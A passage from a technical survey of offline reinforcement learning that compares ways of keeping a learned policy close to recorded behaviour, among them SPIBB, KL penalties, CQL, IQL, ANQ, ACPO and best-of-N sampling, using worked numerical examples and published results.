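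The baseline was a partly trained network with some randomness in its choices. Over 300 runs, a standard deep Q-network (DQN) trained on the same records did much worse than the baseline on average, and its worst 10% of runs got the lowest possible score. SPIBB beat the baseline's average when N∧ was at least 1, and the average of the baseline's worst 10% when N∧ was at least 8. Setting N∧ to 1 blocks changes to the baseline only where the data holds less than the equivalent of one exact match, so most of the average harm seems to have come from actions with almost no data. Avoiding the occasional very bad policy required several times more data.

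### A budget instead of a cut-off

A threshold on counts treats similar cases very differently. If N∧ is 10, SPIBB cannot change the probability of an action with nine records at all, but it can raise that of an action with eleven to 1. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) proposed a gradual version, Soft-SPIBB, in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*. It gives each state a budget ε for departures from the baseline π_b:

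sum over actions of e(s, a) · |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε

The error term e(s, a) is proportional to one over the square root of the number of records, so changing the probability of a rare action uses more of the budget. Suppose the constant of proportionality is 1, action A has 100 records and action B has four. Their errors are 0.1 and 0.5, so moving a share m of the probability from A to B uses 0.6m. With a budget of 0.3, the program can move at most half of the probability. If B had 400 records, the move would use 0.15m and the program could move all of it. With only four records for B, SPIBB with N∧ = 10 would move nothing to it.

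In the randomly generated environments with a strong baseline, a fast approximate form of Soft-SPIBB did better than SPIBB both on average and in its worst runs. It also did better on the helicopter task, and its results depended less on the exact setting. At their best settings on the helicopter task, both methods scored higher in their worst 10% of runs than the baseline's average.

The theoretical guarantee for Soft-SPIBB's main algorithm relies on an assumption that *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) shows to be false in very simple cases. The assumption limits how fast uncertainty grows from one step to the next: the expected error at the next state and action must be less than 1/γ times the current error, where γ is the discount factor. Suppose that an action leads to either of two states with equal probability and appears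 100 times in the records. Each of the two states then has about 50 records, so its error is about √2, or 1.41, times as large. At γ = 0.95 the assumption allows a factor of only 1.05. Two equally likely outcomes are enough to break it whenever γ exceeds 0.707, and more outcomes break it at lower values. Nadjahi and her co-authors used γ = 0.95 in their original experiments, but in the random environments they had used, Scholl and colleagues found no case with γ above 0.6 where the assumption held for every state and action.

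The assumption fails because the records spread over more and more states as episodes branch. Soft-SPIBB's simulation results still stand, and the failure does not show that it is unsafe in practice. Scholl and colleagues restored a guarantee by adding a condition that, in every state, the new policy must favour actions whose recorded returns are at least as high, on average, as those of the baseline's actions. The loss is then at most ε · G/(1 − γ) with probability 1 − δ, where G is the largest possible return. But the settings that performed best in their random environments were ε = 2 and δ = 1. At γ = 0.95, these give a limit of 40 times the largest possible return, with a guaranteed probability of zero. They conclude that the bounds become useful only with huge amounts of data. The best performer in the SPIBB family was another variant with no guarantee, which counts only increases in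 an action's probability against the budget.

They also found that a ban could improve a different kind of method, which lowers the estimated value of actions with uncertain results. This method sometimes chose actions that were not in the records. It performed much better when the researchers set the probability of those actions to zero wherever possible.

### Counting the state as well as the action

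SPIBB needs to know the baseline policy's action probabilities, which are often unknown. A hospital, for example, has records of what its physicians did, but not the probabilities with which they chose each action. Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) point out in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* that estimates of these probabilities from the records are least reliable in the states where SPIBB relies on them. If a state has two records, both of the same action, the estimated baseline takes that action every time. SPIBB then copies this choice and gives the action's value full weight in its targets, even if the physicians would usually have done something else.

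Their alternative filters on the joint frequency of state and action, μ(s, a), which is the share of all recorded decisions that consist of taking action a in state s. A pair passes if its estimated share is at least b. With n records, this amounts to requiring b · n records of the pair, and Liu and colleagues note that b · n plays the same role as N∧. The learning target becomes

target = r + γ · max over a′ of ζ(s′, a′) · Q(s′, a′)

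where ζ is 1 for pairs that pass and 0 for the rest. Values must be scaled so that 0 is the worst possible, and an excluded pair then counts as worthless. Unlike the relative mask, the joint filter can exclude every action in a rarely recorded state, and the program then learns to avoid actions that lead there. The filter offers no guidance, however, if the program ends up in such a state anyway.

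The researchers call their algorithms "marginalized behavior supported", or MBS. MBS-QI applies the filter to a form of Q-learning that fits repeatedly to the whole data set. MBS-PI applies it to policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. MBS-QL is a version for continuous actions.

### The combination lock

Two small problems show why the state's frequency matters. One is a "combination lock" with two branches, in which the program makes decisions over ten steps and should reach a particular state. The table version of BCQ often failed to find the best policy because it used value estimates from states that the data barely covered. Kumar's method reduces to the same rule when values are stored in a table, and has the same weakness. MBS-PI and MBS-QI found the best policy.

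An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the data contain 10,000 episodes from a policy that, at each step, takes one action with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4. The less common action has a ratio of 0.67, so it passes a relative threshold of 0.3. An episode reaches the last state of the lock only if it takes this action nine times in a row. The probability of that is 0.4⁹, or about 0.00026, so the data contain about three such episodes. Suppose the final action there gives a reward of 1 with probability 10%, while a well-recorded alternative route always gives 0.25. With three records, there is a 27% chance that at least one includes the reward. The estimate is then at least 0.33, and the program chooses the lock, which is worth only 0.1. BCQ's mask allows every action on the way, even though the final value is estimated from only three records.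 A joint filter that requires ten records excludes the final action.

More data can make this problem worse before it makes it better. With 1,000 episodes, the records would probably not contain the last state at all, so no lucky result could distort the estimate. With a million, they would contain about 260 visits to that state, and the estimate would be fairly accurate. Liu and colleagues observed this pattern in their other problem, which lasted two steps. As the data grew, rare events began to appear and the older methods succeeded less often, until there were enough records to correct the estimates. SPIBB was among the methods that failed there, because it had to estimate the behaviour policy. It handles rare states correctly when it knows that policy.

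### CartPole and Hopper

Liu and colleagues then tested MBS-QI on CartPole, in which a program balances a pole on a moving cart. They divided the continuous states into 10,000 groups and recorded 10,000 decisions from a nearly optimal policy, an average of one per group. They varied the share of random actions from 10% to 90%. MBS-QI did better than both cloning and unrestricted learning at every level of randomness, which neither BCQ nor SPIBB did. Its advantage over SPIBB was small, and the two tied in most settings. The researchers chose the best threshold for each method after seeing the results, and tried only two thresholds for BCQ, 0 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.3 might have changed the comparison, though it would not have removed BCQ's difficulty with rare states.

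The Hopper test shows the effect of the state filter more directly, because MBS-QL is almost the same as BCQ with the filter added. A second generative model estimates how typical each state is of the recorded data, and the learning targets ignore future value from states that score below the 2nd percentile of the recorded states. The data were 100,000 decisions by the same kind of noisy expert that Fujimoto and colleagues had used. BCQ reached a good policy, better than cloning, but lost it as training continued, while MBS-QL kept its gains. MBS-QL also did better than BCQ at all three tested limits on action adjustment. The evidence is limited to five training runs per method on one simulated robot, but it suggests that a small fraction of unusual states can spoil the values learned for the rest.

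### What the bound says about the trade-off

Older theory for offline learning assumed that the data covered the states and actions of every possible policy. Medical records would hardly ever meet this condition, since physicians seldom make obviously bad decisions. Liu and colleagues need coverage only for the policy that they want to match. In simplified form, their bound for MBS-PI is

shortfall ≤ (U/b) · E/(1 − γ)³ + V · ε/(1 − γ)

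The shortfall can be measured against any comparison policy. E combines the errors from limited data, the networks and estimating the frequencies, and V is the largest possible return. U is the highest probability that any policy could have of being at a given state-action pair at a given step, which is at most 1 when there are finitely many pairs. The ratio U/b therefore limits how much more often a policy could visit a permitted pair than the data did. If U is 1 and b is 0.001, a policy might visit a pair up to 1,000 times as often as the data did, so an error that had little effect in training could have up to 1,000 times the effect in use.

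The escape probability, ε, is the share of its time that the comparison policy spends on pairs that the filter excludes, with later steps counting for less. Raising b reduces U/b but increases ε, because the filter then excludes more of what a good policy would do. Suppose that γ = 0.9, U = 1, and the best policy spends 1% of its time on pairs with a frequency below 0.001 and 5% on pairs with a frequency below 0.01. Raising b from 0.001 to 0.01 then cuts the multiplier on E from a million to 100,000, but raises the second term from 0.1V to 0.5V, half of the largest possible return. More data reduces E, but it reduces the second term only if b is also lowered.

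Multipliers this large make the bound useless for predicting actual losses, as with Kumar's bound for masks. The bound does show that the filter should work well when at least one good policy keeps to common situations. If the behaviour policy spent much of its time on rare pairs, its escape probability is high, and the bound does not guarantee that the new policy will match it. By contrast, SPIBB would keep the old behaviour in those situations, if the engineers knew what it was.

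### Counting in large state spaces

Counts stop being informative when there are many more situations than records. With 10,000 recorded decisions in Rawat's retail simulation, at most about 4% of the state-price combinations could have had ten or more records. A count threshold of ten would have blocked the unreliable estimates, but SPIBB would then have kept the old, mostly random prices almost everywhere. Learning more from such scarce data requires some way of generalising between states.

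Pseudo-counts generalise by treating similar states as partly the same. The version in the helicopter test relies on a distance that reflects real similarity between states. This is reasonable for position and velocity, though measuring velocity in different units would change the counts. With images, two screens that differ in a few pixels may require opposite actions. Exploration researchers have developed pseudo-counts that use neural networks. Both SPIBB papers suggest these for larger problems, but neither tests them.

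*Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes deep-SPIBB, an algorithm that replaces counts with learned estimates of uncertainty. Using these estimates to restrict changes to the policy worked better than using them to lower the values. When the estimates were good, deep-SPIBB also outperformed BCQ and CQL, neither of which measures uncertainty. Good estimates were harder to obtain on Atari games, and the researchers think better ones could improve the results there dramatically. They had no version for continuous actions. The case for masking by the amount of data is therefore clearest in small problems, since in large ones it depends on an uncertainty estimate that may be wrong about unfamiliar cases.

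Recent work has not closed this gap for fixed data sets. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) still builds on SPIBB and its count threshold. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) observe that existing guarantees mostly apply to small environments with fixed data, and they extend the idea to deep networks by letting the program collect new data as it learns. In one of their examples, the old policy almost never visited a region where the true reward is negative, so the learned model wrongly predicts a reward of 20 there. A program that planned with this model without restrictions would choose to go to that region.

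Their remedy limits how far each update can change the policy. An action's new probability divided by its old one must lie between 2 − C and C, where C is a number between 1 and 2. With C = 1.2, a probability of 1% can rise to at most 1.2% after one update and about 6% after ten. On 57 Atari games, the algorithm matched or beat strong alternatives, including PPO, a standard method for learning by trial and error. The limit is based on likelihood rather than counts of data, but it works because raising an action's probability produces more data about that action, which doesn't happen when learning from fixed records.

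## The case for penalties and cautious values instead of a mask

A mask forbids actions that the cloned policy is unlikely to take, however large the gain. Some researchers would penalise these actions instead, so that the agent can still take one if the gain is large enough. Others would do without the cloned policy and lower the value estimates for actions with little data behind them, so that the agent no longer favours them.

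### A price on unlikely actions

The usual charge depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another. In each state, the program looks for the policy π that maximises

average Q under π − β · KL(π, G)

where KL(π, G) is the average, under π, of log(π(a|s)/G(a|s)). G is again the cloned policy, and the weight β sets the size of the charge. The divergence is zero when π matches G, and it grows as π moves probability to actions that G rates as unlikely.

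To find the best policy, define Z as the sum of G(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/β) over all actions, and consider the policy

π\*(a|s) = G(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms gives Q(s, a) = β · log(π\*(a|s)/G(a|s)) + β · log Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves β · log Z − β · KL(π, π\*). The first term is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π = π\*. The best policy is therefore π\*, which gives each action a probability proportional to its cloned probability times exp(Q/β).

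The most probable action under this policy is the one with the highest score, Q + β · log G. The five-action example gives these scores:

| Action | Cloned probability | Q | Score at β = 1 | Score at β = 2 | Score at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 4 | 3.31 | 2.61 | 1.92 |
| B | 0.30 | 5 | 3.80 | 2.59 | 1.39 |
| C | 0.12 | 6.5 | 4.38 | 2.26 | 0.14 |
| D | 0.07 | 7 | 4.34 | 1.68 | −0.98 |
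| E | 0.01 | 12 | 7.39 | 2.79 | −1.82 |

E has the highest score at β = 1 and A has the highest at β = 3, with the switch at about β = 2.05. B, C and D don't have the highest score at any β, although the mask selected B at τ = 0.3 and D at τ = 0.1.

Under the penalty, an action that is k times rarer than another is preferred only if its Q is more than β · log k higher. E is 50 times rarer than A, so at β = 3 its Q must be more than 11.7 higher, but it is only 8 higher. If an error raised E's estimated Q from 12 to 16, the difference would be 12 and E would be preferred again. Whatever the value of β, a large enough error in Q can make the policy prefer an action that a mask would exclude. A KL penalty completely rules out only actions with a cloned probability of exactly zero, and neural networks rarely output exact zeros.

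A program that samples from π\* runs a further risk, because at β = 3 it takes E 9.4% of the time, compared with 1% under the cloned policy. If E really causes a serious injury worth −50 and the other estimates are correct, the sampled policy earns about 0 on average, while the cloned policy earns 4.27. A program that always takes the highest-scoring action avoids this particular loss.

The penalty uses information that a mask discards, because it still favours the more common actions among those a mask would permit. It also lowers the learning targets by replacing the maximum over next actions with β · log Z. In the example, this target is 5.27 at β = 3, close to the mask's 5 at τ = 0.3 and far below the unrestricted 12. If the penalty is added to the reward at every step, the value function also accounts for later departures from the data, which a mask applied one action at a time does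 not measure.

### Penalties in dialogue and robot control

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested this approach, which they call KL-control, on chatbots. For each action, the chatbot chose the next word from a vocabulary of 20,000. The records held 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 earlier chatbots. The reward came mostly from signs that the user was enjoying the conversation, such as laughter and cheerful or long replies. The records were too few to train a good cloned policy, so the researchers penalised departures from a language model they had already trained on other dialogue.

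Jaques and colleagues compared KL-control with unrestricted Q-learning and with a simple discrete form of BCQ, which sampled words from the language model and chose the one with the highest Q-value. Ninety crowd workers talked to the bots and rated them from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy. The best KL-control bot scored 14.67 in total, unrestricted Q-learning 11.91 and BCQ 10.58. Jaques and colleagues think BCQ failed because its value network had drifted away from realistic language, so its estimates for plausible words were no longer reliable. The KL penalty kept the language model's probabilities in the policy itself.

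The BCQ that Jaques and colleagues tested had no threshold, so an implausible word could be chosen whenever it appeared among the candidates. With a threshold, BCQ beat KL-control in all nine Atari games tested by Fujimoto and colleagues. The dialogue result is therefore good evidence that a penalty works better than crude sampling, but little evidence about how a penalty compares with a mask. Jaques and colleagues also concede that users reacted better to their bots than to the original language model but did not rate the bots' quality higher.

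Other penalties use different measures of distance. BRAC (behaviour-regularised actor-critic) subtracts a divergence from a cloned policy, much as KL-control does. TD3+BC, designed for continuous actions, needs no cloned policy. It trains the policy to maximise

Q(s, π(s)) / (average size of Q) − β · (π(s) − a)²

where a is the recorded action. Dividing by the average size of Q matters because β has to be in the same units as the reward. If an engineer doubled every reward in the five-action example, the switch from E to A would move from β = 2.05 to 4.09. A mask's threshold applies to a ratio of probabilities and needs no such adjustment.

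A squared distance can also pull the policy towards an action that nobody took. If half of the recorded drivers steered around an obstacle at −1 and the other half at +1, the penalty is lowest at 0, which steers straight into the obstacle. A mask based on an accurate cloned policy would forbid 0.

### Data of uneven quality

The main objection to penalties is that they tie the new policy to the average quality of the recorded behaviour. Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the term density constraint for any rule that keeps the new policy's probabilities close to the behaviour policy's. If the KL divergence is at most 2ε, they prove that

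new policy's return ≤ behaviour policy's return + 2R/(1 − γ)² · √ε

where R is the largest possible reward per step. At γ = 0.99 the last term is 20,000R · √ε, but no policy can earn more than 100R in total. The bound therefore rules nothing out unless ε is below 0.000025. It shows that the limit depends on the behaviour policy's average return, but it can't show that penalised policies do badly in practice.

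In the earlier example, the behaviour policy took A, worth 0, 90% of the time and B, worth 100, the rest. If the KL divergence from that policy may not exceed 0.51, the new policy can take B only about half the time and earns about 50. A support constraint, which allows any action the behaviour policy sometimes takes, lets the new policy take B every time and earn 100. The objection to penalties therefore supports only a loose mask, because a strict one would exclude B and earn 0, which is less than the policy earns under the penalty.

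Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets* that penalties fail most clearly when behaviour is consistent in some states and varied in others. Nearly all drivers stop at a red light, but they merge onto a highway in many ways, some of them dangerous. A good program should copy the drivers at the light and pick the best of their recorded behaviour when merging. A penalty with the same weight everywhere tends to be too weak at the light or too strong on the highway.

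Singh and colleagues built a maze to test this. The behaviour policy always moved towards the goal in the narrow hallways but usually moved away from it in the wide rooms, with a bias of 80%. Two standard methods that keep close to the behaviour policy failed to reach the goal at every restriction strength they tried. When the restriction was strong, the program copied the bad moves in the rooms, and when it was weak, the program hit the hallway walls. Their own method, designed for uneven data, succeeded 80% of the time.

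An invented example shows how narrow the margin for compromise can be. Suppose that in a room the bad move has a cloned probability of 0.8 and the good one 0.05, and that choosing the good move raises the return by 0.02. The good move is 16 times rarer, so it wins only if β is below 0.02/log 16, or about 0.007. In a hallway, suppose the cloned policy gives a fatal move one-thousandth of the probability of the safe one. At β = 0.007, overestimating the fatal move's return by 0.05 is enough to make it win. A mask with τ = 0.05 allows the good move in the room, where the probability ratio is 0.0625, and forbids the fatal move in the hallway, where it is 0.001. At the usual τ of 0.3, however, the mask would also forbid the good move.

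Singh and colleagues also measure unevenness. For each state, they divide the divergence between the new policy and the behaviour policy by the state's share of the data, then take the square root. The measure is the average squared difference between these values for pairs of states that the new policy visits. It is zero if the new policy departs equally in every state and the data covers all states equally, however large the departure. They prove that when the measure is high, a penalty must either be strong enough to limit improvement or give a weaker safety guarantee.

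Their remedy, ReDS, extends conservative Q-learning (CQL) by also lowering the values of some familiar actions. It trains an extra model to find these actions, which are common in the records but have poor estimated values. The policy can then move away from common bad actions without leaving the support. The table gives scores out of 100. The maze tasks use a simulated four-legged robot, and the other tasks use a simulated arm that works from camera images.

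| Task and data | CQL | CQL with ReDS |
|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, noise varies by region | 55 | 73 |
| Medium maze, bias varies by region | 73 | 74 |
| Large maze, noise varies by region | 42 | 53 |
| Large maze, bias varies by region | 50 | 45 |
| Picking and placing an object | 6.5 | 15.1 |
| Sorting objects, fairly even data | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| Sorting objects, very uneven data | 6.1 | 23.1 |

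ReDS helped most where the data was most uneven and made almost no difference to the easier sorting task. The researchers picked the best version of each policy by its true performance, which an engineer with only recorded data could not do. An older support method, BEAR, scored zero in the large mazes, so aiming to stay within the support does not guarantee a good result.

Singh and colleagues concede that penalties do well on D4RL, the standard collection of data sets for offline learning. By their measure, though, D4RL's maze data is far more even than their own. Published comparisons may therefore overstate how well penalties would work on records pooled from many people. This is less of a concern for a team whose records come from one consistent source.

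### Making the values cautious

CQL does not need a cloned policy. Its training minimises

α · (average Q of the current policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions) + ½ · average of (Q − target)²

The last part is the ordinary value update. The part weighted by α lowers the estimates of actions that the current policy favours and raises those of recorded actions, and the two effects cancel where the policy and the records agree. When values are stored in a table, one update gives

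Q(s, a) = target − α · (π(a|s)/π_b(a|s) − 1)

where π_b is the behaviour policy. Suppose that α is 0.1 and the current policy takes E 90% of the time, while the behaviour policy took it 1% of the time. The deduction is 0.1 × 89 = 8.9, which cuts E's estimate from 12 to 3.1. D now has the highest value, so the policy turns to D. If it takes D 90% of the time, the next update deducts about 1.2 from D's original 7, and C moves ahead.

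This formula contains the same ratio of probabilities as a penalty, so CQL still depends on how often the behaviour policy took each action, even though it avoids errors in a cloned policy. Singh and colleagues and Mao and colleagues both class it as a density constraint for this reason. CQL can also raise the value of a bad action merely because the action is common, a fault that ReDS corrects.

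Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never asks for the value of an unrecorded action during training. It learns a separate value V(s) for each state by minimising, over recorded actions, the average of

|w − 1[x < 0]| · x², where x = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The term 1[x < 0] is 1 when x is negative and 0 otherwise, so errors are weighted by w when Q is above V and by 1 − w when Q is below V. At w = 0.5, V is the average value of the recorded actions, and as w approaches 1, V approaches the highest value among them. If two actions worth 0 and 10 are equally common, V is 5 at w = 0.5 and 9 at w = 0.9. The target for Q is r + γ · V(s′), with no maximum over actions.

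IQL rests on the same main premise as the mask, that values without data deserve no trust, and applies it more strictly than BCQ does. This caution does the most harm when good actions are rare. If the action worth 10 makes up only a tenth of the records, V at w = 0.9 falls from 9 to 5. IQL's last step trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, with weights proportional to exp((Q − V)/β). With enough data and a flexible network, this gives the same policy as the KL penalty, with probabilities proportional to the behaviour policy's times exp(Q/β).

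An ensemble is a set of value networks that start from different random weights. Where data is scarce, the networks should disagree more, so the program uses the lowest estimate:

cautious value = min of Q₁(s, a), …, Q_N(s, a)

If the estimates are independent and normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation σ, the lowest estimate is about m − 1.54σ for ten networks, m − 2.25σ for 50 and m − 3.04σ for 500. Suppose the five-action example has 200 decisions in all, and σ for each action is 5 divided by the square root of its number of records. With ten networks, E has the highest cautious value, at 6.6. With 50, E falls to 4.05 and C has the highest, at 4.2. An ensemble can therefore take account of the amount of data, as SPIBB does, without counting records.

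The weak point is the assumption that disagreement between networks reflects the real error, since networks trained on the same records can make the same mistake. In the original BCQ experiments, ensembles of four and ten networks let the policy stray from expert data. A later method, SAC-N, performed well but needed up to 500 networks on some tasks. Its successor, EDAC, needs fewer because it trains them to differ more, but it scored zero on all four uneven maze data sets in the study by Singh and colleagues. Adding an imitation term also makes smaller ensembles workable, which suggests that staying close to the data still helps.

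### Staying near recorded actions

Mao and colleagues wanted a rule that needs no cloned policy but allows more actions than IQL. They sort existing methods into density, sample and support constraints, and propose a fourth type, the neighbourhood constraint. A sample constraint, such as IQL's, uses only recorded actions in the learning targets, while a neighbourhood constraint also allows actions close to a recorded one. The table gives total scores on D4RL, where 0 on a data set matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert.

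| Type of constraint | Method | Walking and running robots, 15 data sets | Mazes, 6 data sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | TD3+BC | 1013.2 | 120.2 |
| Density | CQL | 1010.2 | 218.0 |
| Sample | IQL | 1033.1 | 392.4 |
| Support | BCQ | 968.0 | 142.8 |
| Support | SPOT | 1139.9 | 359.6 |
| Neighbourhood | ANQ | 1194.5 | 441.6 |

SPOT estimates the density of recorded actions with a generative model and discourages the policy from choosing actions where that density is low. ANQ, the new method, allows an action if its distance from some action recorded in that state is at most

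ε · exp(−α · A(s, a))

where A(s, a), the advantage, is how much better the recorded action is than the state's estimated value. At ε = 0.1 and α = 1, a recorded action with an advantage of 1 has a radius of 0.04, and one with an advantage of −1 has a radius of 0.27. The program thus searches widely around poor actions, where improvement is easier, and stays close to good ones.

ANQ trains a small extra network to find the best adjustment to each recorded action. It then estimates the state's value from the adjusted actions, using the same asymmetric average as IQL, and trains the policy to imitate them. BCQ's perturbation model is similar, but it adjusts samples from a generative model, which may be unlike anything in the data. In practice, ANQ too enforces its limit with a penalty on the size of the adjustment.

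Searching near recorded actions accounts for much of ANQ's advantage over IQL. On 12 of the robot data sets, IQL scored 718.8 in total and ANQ 875.4. When Mao and colleagues replaced the trained adjustments with random ones, ANQ's total fell to 656.7. These results count against the strictest form of the argument for a ban, because unrecorded actions close to the data were often worth taking. But when the researchers allowed larger neighbourhoods, performance first rose and then fell, and in some runs the value estimates diverged.

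Mao and colleagues also tested how well the types of constraint work with poor data. They mixed random and expert data in different proportions, keeping the total at a million transitions. ANQ generally did better than CQL, IQL and SPOT, and its lead grew as the share of expert data fell. They argue that SPOT's generative model doesn't represent a mixture of very different behaviours well, and that the low average quality of the data hurts CQL. They tuned SPOT separately for each mixture but kept ANQ's main setting fixed, so the tuning did not favour ANQ.

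In another test, the researchers discarded part of the maze data at random. ANQ beat IQL and SPOT at almost every level of data removal, and its lead grew as the data shrank. SPOT had fewer examples from which to learn the behaviour policy, and IQL had fewer good actions to copy. However, the researchers gave ANQ larger neighbourhoods in this test than in the standard comparison, and found that this was important to its success.

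The theory behind ANQ has gaps that matter for safety. With enough recorded actions in a state, the neighbourhoods together approximate the behaviour policy's support. But the number required grows roughly as (2/ε)^d, where ε is the neighbourhood radius and d is the number of dimensions of an action. With eight dimensions, halving the radius requires about 256 times as many records of that state. In continuous tasks a state seldom recurs exactly, so the data may contain only one record of it. The rule also needs a meaningful distance between actions, so it suits joint forces but not a choice between unrelated drugs, while a mask works for both.

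Support methods remain competitive where the behaviour policy is easy enough to model. In a wider comparison by Mao and colleagues, the support method SVR scored 1200.5 on the walking and running robots, slightly above ANQ's 1194.5. BCQ's low scores in the table are therefore due to both the restriction and the way BCQ enforces it.

### Choosing the type of restriction automatically

Recent work treats these restrictions as points on a single scale. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ask for a policy with high values and some randomness, on condition that its actions have an average log-probability of at least ε under the cloned policy. Attaching a multiplier λ to this condition gives the objective

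average under π of [Q(s, a) − β · log π(a|s) + λ · log G(a|s)]

This is the earlier problem with G raised to the power λ/β, so the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to

G(a|s)^(λ/β) · exp(Q(s, a)/β)

At λ = β this is the KL penalty. As λ grows, the values matter less and the policy increasingly imitates the most common actions. At λ = 0, the cloned probabilities only rule out actions whose probability is exactly zero. Han and colleagues equate this case with a support constraint.

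A support constraint in this literal sense gives no protection in the five-action example. At λ = 0 and β = 1, the program takes E almost 99% of the time, because the cloned policy gives E a small but nonzero probability. The mask excludes E only because its threshold is well above zero. The scale therefore runs from imitation to free choice among recorded actions, and no point on it corresponds to a mask with a substantial threshold.

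During training, the algorithm, ACPO, raises λ when the policy's actions are too unlikely on average and lowers it when they are more typical than the condition requires. In tests, λ often rose early and then declined, which Han and colleagues attribute to the value estimates being least reliable at the start. They also ran versions with λ fixed at the settings for support, KL and imitation, using the same method to train the value estimates. The adaptive version did best on all six data sets they show.

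ACPO also scored highest on NeoRL2, a set of seven simulated tasks modelled on problems in industry, nuclear fusion and health care, with limited data and delayed effects. The recorded behaviour scored 426.2 in total, plain cloning 435.0, TD3+BC 448.6 and ACPO 512.2. CQL scored 396.7 and EDAC 371.2, so both would have been worse than keeping the existing policy. On the blood glucose task, the recorded behaviour scored 73.9, CQL 11.0, EDAC 8.1 and ACPO 94.9. Cautious values that are not tied directly to recorded behaviour can apparently fail badly on safety-critical problems. The tests had only three runs per method and did not include BCQ or a mask.

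ACPO's condition applies to an average over states, because Han and colleagues considered a separate condition for every state impractical. Suppose the average log-probability must be at least −0.7, and in 99 states out of 100 the policy takes an action with a log-probability of −0.5 (a probability of about 61%). In the remaining state, it could take an action with a log-probability of −20 (about two in a billion) and still meet the condition. A mask would forbid that action because it checks every state separately.

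Like a mask, the method needs an accurate cloned policy. Han and colleagues compared a simple bell-shaped model of the recorded actions with a variational autoencoder, the kind of model that BCQ uses. The two did about equally well on most of nine robot data sets, but the autoencoder did much worse on two from a walking robot. When the researchers randomly altered recorded actions in those two sets, the autoencoder still rated many of them as likely. A mask built on that model would probably have permitted them.

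## Sampling candidates from the cloned policy and keeping the best

A mask needs a probability for every action it might forbid, but there are too many possible robot movements or sentences to list. Some generative models that imitate such behaviour well also don't give a usable probability for each sample. The usual solution is best-of-N, which draws N candidates from the cloned policy, estimates the value of each and takes the one with the highest estimate. BCQ used an early version, with an extra network that adjusted the candidates.

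### How the number of candidates restricts the choice

An action with cloned probability p appears at least once among N independent draws with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

For p = 0.01, this is about 10% at N = 10, 28% at N = 32 and 63% at N = 100. N therefore works as a soft threshold. Actions much rarer than 1 in N seldom appear and much more common ones nearly always do, but the rule sets no probability below which an action is forbidden. Raising N has a similar effect to lowering τ.

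In the five-action example, the program takes E if it is among the candidates, otherwise D if that is available, and so on. The table gives the percentage chance of each choice.

| Action | Estimated value Q | N = 1 | N = 3 | N = 10 | N = 32 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 50 | 12.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 30 | 38.7 | 10.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| C | 6.5 | 12 | 26.7 | 32.7 | 6.9 | 0 |
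| D | 7 | 7 | 19.2 | 47.0 | 65.6 | 36.6 |
| E | 12 | 1 | 3.0 | 9.6 | 27.5 | 63.4 |

Suppose again that E causes an injury worth −50 and that the other estimates are correct. The program then earns an average of 4.27 with one candidate, 4.02 with three, 1.17 with ten and −8.71 with 32, while its own estimate rises from 4.89 to 8.34 over the same range. The risk also accumulates over decisions. In twenty decisions with ten candidates each, E has an 87% chance of appearing at least once among the 200 draws, whereas a mask that excludes E keeps it out of every decision.

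Best-of-N does have a safety property that a KL penalty lacks. Because 1 − (1 − p)^N is never more than Np, no action can become more than N times as likely as it was under the cloned policy. If the cloned policy makes a certain dangerous move once in a million decisions, best-of-32 makes it at most 32 times in a million, however wrong the value function is. (Quantilizers rely on a similar cap.)

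There is also a fixed limit on the KL divergence from the cloned policy. Let F be the share of the cloned policy's probability that lies on actions with a lower estimate than a. If no two actions have the same estimate, a wins when one draw lands on it and the other N − 1 land below it. Its density is therefore N · F^(N−1) times its density under the cloned policy, and the logarithm of this ratio is log N + (N − 1) · log F. For the winning action, log F averages −1/N, which gives

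KL divergence = log N − (N − 1)/N

This is about 1.4 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at N = 10, 2.5 at N = 32 and 3.6 at N = 100. If some actions have equal estimates, or the actions are discrete, the formula is an upper bound. The formula doesn't depend on the value function, so the limit holds even when every estimate is wrong.

### Sampling with better imitation models

Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu (2020), in *EMaQ*, removed BCQ's adjustment network and relied on sampling alone, both for choosing actions and for the maximum in the learning target. They proved that, when values are stored in a table, one candidate gives the value of the cloned policy itself. As N grows, the learned values never fall, and they approach those of the best policy within the support. The remaining gap is at most

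γ/(1 − γ) · max over states of Δ(s, N)

where Δ(s, N) is how far the best of N draws falls short, on average, of the best supported action. If the best action has a probability of 0.05 and is worth 1 more than every other, Δ is 0.60 at N = 10, 0.19 at N = 32 and 0.006 at N = 100.

The proof assumes an accurate cloned policy and accurate values. When Ghasemipour and colleagues varied N from 5 to 400 on simulated robots, performance rose with N on some data sets but tended to fall on those that mixed expert and mediocre behaviour. They suggest that a small N limits the damage from bad value estimates because the program draws overrated actions less often. Small values of N also worked surprisingly well. On HalfCheetah, picking the best of five random actions raised the return from 0 to 2,000.

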